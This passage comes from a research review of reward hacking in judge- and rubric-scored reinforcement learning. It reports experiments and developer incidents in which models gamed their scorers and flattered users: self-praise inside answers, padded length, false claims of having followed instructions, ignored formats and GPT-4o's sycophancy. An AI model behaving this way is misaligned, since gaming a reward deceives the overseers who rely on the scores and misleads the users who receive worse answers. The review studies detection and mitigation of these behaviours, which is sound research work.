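In a normal run, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases the policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$R = J + \alpha\, b$$

where $J$ is an ordinary rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in the main runs. Since they recorded $J$ separately, they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus at the expense of the task.

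They planted four preferences, one at a time: particular words, polite or reassuring closing phrases, praise of the answer within the answer, and a rigid three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B on either instruction-following or medical prompts. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of preference and prompt type.

| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
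|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. On both kinds of prompt, the policy exploited a feature sooner when the odds ratio was higher. If a feature tends to appear in good answers, training on the task makes it more frequent, and the policy soon has many examples of answers that earn the bonus to learn from. Three points for each kind of prompt is not much evidence, but the order is the same in both.

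If the pattern holds more widely, a policy should learn a judge's preference for longer answers early in training, because thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones. This remains a guess, since the researchers did not plant a length preference.

Some features are also harder to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the three-part structure in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. In training, it adopted the structure much more slowly than the other features. The size of the bonus made little difference. The share of high-scoring answers with the structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

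The policies that learned the planted preferences did worse at their tasks than a policy from an ordinary run without a planted bias. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions, the starting model scored 31.7, the ordinary policy scored 33.3, and the three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the ordinary run raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The hacked policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, and the other two scored 44.4 and 43.2.

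Arena-Hard scores, which come from an LLM judge, largely failed to reflect the damage. The policy that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, while the policy from the ordinary run scored 8.5, so a team that relied on this benchmark would have picked the hacked policy.

CHERRL can also test methods for detecting hacking, because the researchers know roughly when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the training log (prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores) but cannot see the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, measures how often that feature occurs, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread quickly. The best version found the onset in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. The three-part structure accounted for 82 of those steps, because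 it spread so gradually that its starting point depends partly on how onset is defined.

A general coding agent with the same underlying model also found all six onsets, but its estimates were off by a total of 198 steps. Monitors that examined samples from 16 fixed steps, one step at a time, found only three of the six, even when they could see the scores. A three-part answer or a friendly closing becomes suspicious only when half the answers have it. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, while real judges have many.

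### When the rubric leaves something out

A strong judge greatly reduced undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. To find out whether the answers had also improved, they compared the medical policy trained with that judge to the original model on 500 prompts. The same three frontier models judged each pair of answers twice, with and without the rubric.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

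| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics account for much of this pattern. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a stylistic feature, made up 90.2% of their weight. Only 8.6% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer. They rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the judges' safety ratings did not improve.

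The answers also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, it made more factual claims and a larger number of them were wrong, but the proportion of wrong claims was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. This suggests that errors increased because the policy made many more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. A 7-billion-parameter model can't easily lower its error rate.

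Part of the drop in the ratings may come from the judging instructions. For judging without a rubric, the researchers listed conciseness as one of the five qualities and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Without this guidance, a judge might have rated the trained model higher, especially since LLM judges often prefer longer answers. But the instructions can't explain the fall in correctness, and few patients would want an answer nearly three times as long with more mistakes.

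The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts and found a milder version of the same result, with overall quality down by 0.24. They connect this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But they tested the same policy, which had never trained on those rubrics, so the rubrics' balance cannot have changed how it wrote. Quality more likely fell less because the prompts were different. Only a new training run with more balanced rubrics would show how much the balance matters.

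In this comparison, switching from the weak judge to the strong one also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. All four policies still lost to the original model when the judges had no rubric.

### Why the omitted qualities get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for why qualities that a reward ignores often get worse when a system optimises that reward. The argument covers any system that optimises a reward on someone's behalf, and the paper does not involve language models.

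In their model, a person is better off with more of each of $L$ attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The reward depends on only some of the attributes. Their first theorem shows that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could increase the reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

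They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The system has four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, and the person's utility is the sum of the attributes. The same numbers can describe an assistant's answers. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the reward counts completeness and safety advice but ignores accuracy and brevity.

| Stage of training | Completeness | Safety advice | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward | True quality |
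|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout. True quality improves at first, then falls below where it started. The early improvement happens because the original answers were accurate and brief but covered too little. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models, but here the reward measures completeness and safety advice without error.

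A second theorem gives two conditions for the loss to have no limit. Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to become bad enough. In the table, the floor at zero limits the loss.

The example also shows why a reward can be right at first and wrong later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

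$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is the gain in utility $U$ for each unit of the limited resource $C$ spent on attribute $s_i$. In the example it equals $1/(2s_i)$, or 0.5 for an attribute at 1 and 0.07 for one at 7. At the start, completeness and safety advice are the best things to reward. By the middle stage all four sensitivities are equal, and from then on the same reward does harm. The remedy in their model is to keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up.

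The medical run fits this description fairly well. The original model's answers were weakest on completeness (4.56) and strongest on relevance (5.91), safety (5.76) and conciseness (5.71), so it was reasonable to start by rewarding completeness. Training continued with the same rubrics after the answers had become long and less accurate.

The theorems don't fit perfectly, because they assume that optimisation continues as far as it can and that the attributes compete. Training runs usually end long before any attribute reaches its minimum. Completeness and brevity compete almost by definition. Completeness and accuracy compete for a small model that gets a steady share of its claims wrong, but a more knowledgeable model might improve both. A quality that the reward omits can also improve if it tends to accompany one that the reward includes.

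In theory, listing every quality in the reward would solve the problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts, which are nearly always incomplete because a complete contract is impossible or too expensive to write. It concludes that designers should plan for the gap. A length rule is a partial solution because it adds brevity to the reward, but not accuracy or relevance. The model suggests that a policy that can no longer gain completeness by writing more may gain it by dropping explanations or caveats. Mahmoud and colleagues did not use a length rule, so their experiments did not test this.

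### Requirements that a scorer overlooks

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of rewarding Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B during training on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. In some runs, GPT-5 judged every answer. In others, the scorer depended on the task, with programs for mathematics and code and a reward model for chat. The researchers chose the scorers for some of these runs, and the RLAR system, an AI agent, found or wrote them for the rest.

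Feng and colleagues report that models trained with GPT-5 alone wrote answers about 30% longer than models trained with partly rule-based rewards. Their table of average lengths gives larger differences. Answers were 43% longer than with RLAR for Llama and 48% longer for Qwen, and more than twice as long as with the scorers the researchers chose. Qwen trained with GPT-5 also got the best chat score, 78.3 against 74.8 for RLAR, but GPT-5 assigned those scores too, so the experiment can't show whether the answers were better or GPT-5 scored them higher for being longer.

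A separate failure occurred with three reward models that scored every task on their own. The training data included two sets of mathematics problems with different instructions for marking the final answer. When trained on any of these reward models, Qwen learned to use one set's format for both. Its score on the other set, GSM8K, fell from 32.0% to zero because the checker could not find the answers. Its score on the set whose format it adopted rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%.

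The policy scored zero because it ignored the requested format, not because it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. The reward models evidently gave little or no weight to which format the prompt had requested, so ignoring the request did not reduce the policy's reward. Qwen trained with GPT-5 as the judge scored 92.0% on GSM8K, so not every scorer that reads the answer has this weakness. This result comes from mathematics, but chat users also make formatting requests, such as asking for a table or for no bullet points.

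### How good are the reference judges?

Most of these findings depend on using a model as the standard. Mahmoud and colleagues tested theirs against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on the criteria the experts marked as met and those they marked as not met. A perfect match scores 100. In medicine, the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

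By that measure, the strong training judge was as good as the panel that checked it. The panel rejected 15–21% of the judge's new credits in medicine, but some of those rejections may have been mistakes. The rise from 39% to 65% with the weak judge is harder to attribute to panel mistakes, because the panel and rubrics stayed the same throughout and the HealthBench score also fell late in the run.

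The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained against these judges. Liu and colleagues' reference judge presumably also does well on ordinary answers, but their policies fooled it completely. A reference judge's record on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of how well it will grade answers from a policy trained for a thousand steps against a similar judge. The "clean" score in CHERRL has the same weakness, since it comes from a language model with its own biases.

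The four studies made few training runs, mostly on small models. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their error bars reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. All the policies had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, except for two larger ones in the weak-judge medical test. Those two scored higher with the panel than the small policy did, but just as large a share of the credit they gained in training was undeserved.

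## What have developers reported about assistants in use?

The policies in those experiments were small, and nobody relied on them as assistants. OpenAI has described two reward failures in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. These accounts show that such failures happen in a finished product at full scale. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a developer changes many things between versions and rarely retrains a large model with a single reward removed. They also don't show how common the failures are, since a company reports only those it notices and chooses to publish.

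### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more frequent, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the share of answers that contained "goblin" is unknown.

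The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", was instructed to be playful and to use language to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

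The instructions explain part of the gap, because they asked for playful language. But the mentions had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, this reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

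That figure is a share of datasets, not of answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were. With group normalisation, a small difference could have been enough, although OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used. It also doesn't say whether the score came from an LLM judge or a trained reward model.

The Nerdy reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers to other prompts. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training in answers with and without those instructions, and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both. If Nerdy answers went from 10 mentions per thousand to 20, for example, other answers might have gone from 1 to 2. This spread is plausible because a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely under one set of instructions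 can make it more likely under others.

The habit also spread through reused training data. OpenAI used some of the models' own rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy their wording regardless of which reward first favoured it. The model then uses the same words more often, and its new rollouts can carry them into later fine-tuning data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

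OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the words fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The drop is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality also removed the instructions to be playful. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is better evidence that the usage had spread. The words persisted in GPT-5.5 because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

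OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. Employees immediately noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt there. The instruction, which The Decoder reproduces in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

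The comparison of answers to the same tasks is fairly strong evidence that the reward favoured these words. Experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues make the rest of OpenAI's account plausible, since their policies quickly learned to exploit a planted preference for particular words. But OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy reward. Another reward or dataset that made the words more common everywhere could also explain why mentions grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy instructions. Nor can the effect of the reward be separated from that of the reused data in OpenAI's account.

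OpenAI notes that no failing evaluation or jump in a training metric pointed to the problem. Although a word is easy to count, someone first had to suspect that this one was worth counting.

### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

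OpenAI trains its chat models on many reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

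Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a model trains on three independent signals with equal weights and equal variance, so that each supplies a third of the variance in the total reward. Adding a fourth such signal reduces each share to a quarter. If the new signal favours agreement and one of the old ones discourages it, the balance shifts toward agreement. OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so the size of the actual shift is unknown.

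The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on both the reward and the A/B test, much as a policy that has learned to exploit a judge scores well with that judge.

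The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model at length and felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It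 also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. The rollback doesn't show how much each change contributed, because it reversed all of them at once. Neither post reports how many answers were sycophantic. Still, the case is a warning against treating human approval as a safe replacement for an LLM judge, since these ratings came from real users.

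### How makers of open-weight models train for chat

Developers that release their models' weights often publish more about their rewards than those that don't. Four reports from 2025 describe how developers scored general chat: *MiniMax-M1* from the Chinese company MiniMax, *Kimi K2* from Moonshot, *Olmo 3* from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* from NVIDIA.

| Report | Judge for open-ended prompts | Form of the verdict | Approach to length |
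|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | A judge that MiniMax trained | −1, 0 or 1 against a reference answer | Monitoring during training, with repairs to the judge |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 itself | Ranking by pairwise comparison under rubrics | A token budget for each type of task |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | A judge trained from Qwen3-235B | Scores from 1 to 5 and a ranking of each pair | Bonuses for being shorter than the rest of the group |
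| Olmo 3 | Qwen3 32B with reasoning off | A score from 0 to 1 | Tried a length rule and dropped it |

MiniMax gives the clearest account of a judge's length bias in a large training run. Its judge compared each answer with a reference that MiniMax had chosen in advance from several models' answers. For prompts with explicit constraints, a program also checked whether the answer satisfied them. The judge scored longer outputs above better, more concise ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax tried to fix this before reinforcement learning by varying the length and quality of the judge's training examples, adding adversarial examples and changing the judge's architecture. These measures often failed to prevent the bias during reinforcement learning.

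This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that a judge's performance on fixed answers barely predicts what happens when a policy trains against it. MiniMax therefore monitored the policy during training and immediately recalibrated the judge if outputs got longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. It also clipped and normalised the rewards to limit the effect of extreme scores. MiniMax's description gives no figures, so it is unclear how much extra length triggered a recalibration, how many recalibrations the run needed, or how long the answers would have become without them.

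NVIDIA doesn't regard the growth in the length of Nemotron 3 Nano's outputs as reward hacking, because most of it was in the reasoning, which the judge never read. NVIDIA compares it to a model reasoning longer to perform better, except that most chat prompts don't need so much reasoning. The argument is sound for the reasoning but doesn't cover any growth in the answers, which the judge did read.

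NVIDIA's length correction was strong. It applies to the reasoning and the answer separately. For each, the shortest in a group of rollouts gets half a point more than the longest, with the others in between. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn another half point, but only if the judge's score for that rollout reaches the group's 80th percentile. A highly rated rollout with the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer therefore gains 2 points over one with the longest of both, which is half the range of the judge's five-point scale.

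The Olmo team tried rewarding the model for hitting a stated length, as Aggarwal and Welleck had done, and found that it did not improve performance on later tests. A length rule could still be useful in chat, since users might welcome shorter answers even if benchmark scores stayed the same. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday chat, the team encouraged concise answers during preference tuning, before reinforcement learning.

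When training Kimi K2, Moonshot set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task. It cut off responses at the limit and penalized those that ran over. Moonshot reports a significant improvement in token efficiency but doesn't quantify it.

None of these accounts includes a matched run without the length control. Li and colleagues made that comparison on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. With plain GRPO and a learned reward, its answers on Arena-Hard grew from an average of 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With their length rule, the average stayed at 1,178 while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

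### Kimi K2's style rules

Moonshot published the criteria that Kimi K2 used to judge its own answers. One favors succinct answers in brief paragraphs or compact lists, and discourages long lists unless the request calls for them. Another covers conversational flow and a suitable tone. A third discourages flattery and remarks about the user's question. Two stricter rules, aimed at reward hacking, forbid the answer from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good answer. Sarch and colleagues had to forbid similar self-praise in their image-question training.

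To check whether answers followed explicit instructions, Moonshot used code for length and style constraints and a language model for constraints that require understanding. It also checked answers for false claims of having followed an instruction.

When a model grades its own answers, its judgement could drift along with its habits. To counter this, Moonshot kept retraining the judge during the run on answers to tasks with checkable solutions, expecting better judgement there to carry over to subjective tasks. It is hard to tell from the finished model whether the improvement carried over. On 17 July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the public Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. People liked its answers, but the ranking can't be credited to any one part of the training.

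Moonshot also warns that its rules may sometimes make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalize disclaimers and hedging and reward a single, direct answer. The two strict rules it published don't mention hedging, so the published list may be incomplete. If a user asks whether to change jobs, for example, a rule meant to remove empty caution could also remove a warning the user needs. Moonshot gives no measurement of how often the model sounds overconfident.

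### Does training on a mixture of tasks help?

The Olmo team compared training on instruction-following prompts alone with training on a mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat. When the model trained on instruction-following prompts alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores, the same trade-off that Pyatkin and colleagues found. The model trained on the mixture did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score high. The team credits the chat judge with keeping the answers well formed. That may be right, but the mixture also added mathematics and code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

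Rewards within each domain were lower in the mixed run, which the team suggests may mean less reward hacking. Less practice in each domain could also explain the lower rewards. NVIDIA reports a similar benefit from mixing. When it trained on one environment at a time, scores on other benchmarks often fell and did not recover.

Two Olmo Instruct models scored lower on a chat benchmark after reinforcement learning, even though general chat supplied 29% of the prompts in the pool for that stage. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct rose from 86.6 to 93.4 on MATH and from 87.3 to 88.8 on IFEval. On AlpacaEval 2, with the correction for length, it fell from 69.7 to 59.8, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 43.3 to 40.9. The scores alone don't show whether reinforcement learning made the answers worse or moved them away from a style that the benchmark's judge rates highly.

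### Reports from late 2026

More recent reports focus heavily on agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Moonshot's July summary of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. In November, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models unrelated to Moonshot's. For the largest, the institute trained five separate experts, none of which specialised in general chat, and then merged their weights into one model. The experts specialised in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when not to answer.

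The institute released the training data, logs and code along with intermediate versions of all six models. Outside researchers with enough computing power could therefore repeat part of the training with one reward changed, which they can't do for ChatGPT.

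## Which safeguards against judge exploitation have been tested?

MiniMax repaired its judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better, but published no figures on how well this worked. Researchers have measured how well several other safeguards work. Some change the reward or the scorer so that there is less to exploit. Others are meant to detect exploitation during training or predict it beforehand. Most of the tests used small policies, often on medical, scientific or mathematical prompts.

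### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric usually rewards the same criteria at every step. If a policy finds that a tidy bulleted summary at the top of every answer passes "is well organised", training reinforces the summary on every prompt whose rubric has that criterion. The remedy in *Rubric Dropout*, a study from August 2026, is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step:

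$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same selected criteria, because otherwise one answer could beat another just by drawing easier ones. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

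Before normalisation, dropout leaves the average advantage unchanged except for scale, but it adds noise. With a fraction $f$ of the criteria left out independently, the variance of an answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on criterion $k$. Suppose half the criteria drop out and two answers both lead by 1 point. If the lead comes from a single criterion, the variance is 0.25. If it comes equally from five, the variance is 0.05. An answer that is better in many ways therefore gets a steadier reward than one that depends on a single trick. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

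GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 policies during training. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their answers to separate prompts. In the ordinary medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The table shows this policy's reference scores, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

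| Training reward | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Drops about 30% of criteria | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Drops about 50% of criteria | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the policy trained on the full rubric lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and the one trained on half the criteria lost 16.4. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, so dropout is most useful to a team that can't tell when the peak has passed.

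The medical gain could also be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria. Late in training, those two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the ordinary run scored 23.2%. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than the medical gain of about 2 points in the table, but much smaller than the 7-point gain in science.

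Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which the rollouts differ most, also did slightly worse, with a late medical score of 27.0%.

Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons, but scored lower (25.1% against 26.2%) in the other pair of 4-billion-parameter medical runs.

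Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks, and it helped little with the criteria closest to style. At step 600, the 8-billion-parameter policy met 35.9% of HealthBench's communication criteria when trained with half the criteria dropped, compared with 35.4% in the ordinary run. On science prompts, every answer from late in the ordinary run hit the maximum length, a problem that a length rule might also have reduced.

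### Criteria against known tricks

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, including ones from earlier in a conversation. In early runs, the model added claims that its answer met every requirement, much like the self-praise that Sarch and colleagues had to forbid. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. Answers could not contain odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and could not end mid-sentence.

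These criteria had an unusually strong effect because the policy received a reward of 1 for meeting the whole rubric and 0 otherwise, so a self-praising answer received no reward. In a weighted rubric, the answer would lose only the weight of one criterion, and self-praise might still raise the total reward if it led the judge to pass several others.

When He and colleagues removed the two criteria, the odd additions and overlong answers returned, but they judged this by reading examples and give no counts. With their full method, which also included a judge fine-tuned on experts' verdicts, the share of answers that met every criterion on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, so this gain can't be attributed to the two criteria alone. Fine-tuning raised the judge's agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 F1 (where 1 is perfect).

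Adding criteria to the judge's rubric takes little extra computation during training, since the judge reads the rubric anyway, but someone has to notice each trick first. A ban on self-praise would not stop a policy from adding reassuring closing phrases, another judge preference that policies learned to exploit in experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues.

### Protecting content from a rule-based reward

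Checks run by a program are even easier to satisfy with a poor answer, so Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents CALIF, a method that needs no second scorer because it uses the frozen copy of the starting model that training already keeps for the KL penalty.

The frozen model receives the user's request without the formal constraints and computes the average log-probability per token of the policy's answer, $\ell$. An answer that ignores the request should look improbable. Rewarding high probability directly produced repetitive text, so the researchers set a range. Its lower end, $\ell_0$, comes from an answer that the starting model wrote to the request with the constraints, and its upper end, $\ell_1$, from one that it wrote without them. If $v$ is the share of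 constraints that the answer satisfies, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus looks small, but among rollouts that pass the same checks it is the only difference, and group normalisation magnifies it.

The researchers tested five setups with policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer dealt with the request on a scale of 1 to 10.

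| Average of five setups | IFBench constraints | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Rules alone | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| Rules with CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the improvement in following constraints. It also uses the starting model's answers as its standard, so it can prevent a decline in quality more easily than it can reward answers better than any the starting model would write.

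### Taking length out of a reward model

A penalty on long answers leaves the scorer's own preference for length in place. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove that preference from the reward model itself. They gave the model two outputs, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), and trained their sum to predict which of two answers people preferred. They also minimised

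$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of answers and $\ell$ is now answer length. This pushes the length output to follow length and the quality output to ignore it. For reinforcement learning, they discarded the length output.

On human-written conversations, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, was then trained on each kind of reward. At equal lengths of about 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the ODIN policies higher, even though the runs with the ordinary reward model had length penalties and more tuning. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. Few other safeguards have been tested on ordinary chat with human raters.

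ODIN's reward model still favoured longer answers more often than people did. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, while the published accuracies imply that ODIN's model chose it in about 73% and the ordinary reward model in about 78%. The correlation between reward and length pools answers to different prompts, so it can be near zero even when the model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt. GRPO responds only to reward differences between answers to the same prompt.

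Later methods refine the correction. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a possibly nonlinear curve to the relation between length and reward, then remove that relation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports reducing the correlation from 0.49 to 0.12 without specifying which bias to avoid. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the score when the model is in use, but only for length and specific formatting features: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

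A length correction can also be too strong. In mathematics training for *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the uncorrected reward favoured short outputs, and output length fell by 35%. With the full correction it rose by 34%, and two intermediate strengths gave changes of −4% and +13%. The strength therefore has to be tuned in training runs, because a correction that looks right on fixed answers can still make the policy's outputs longer or shorter.

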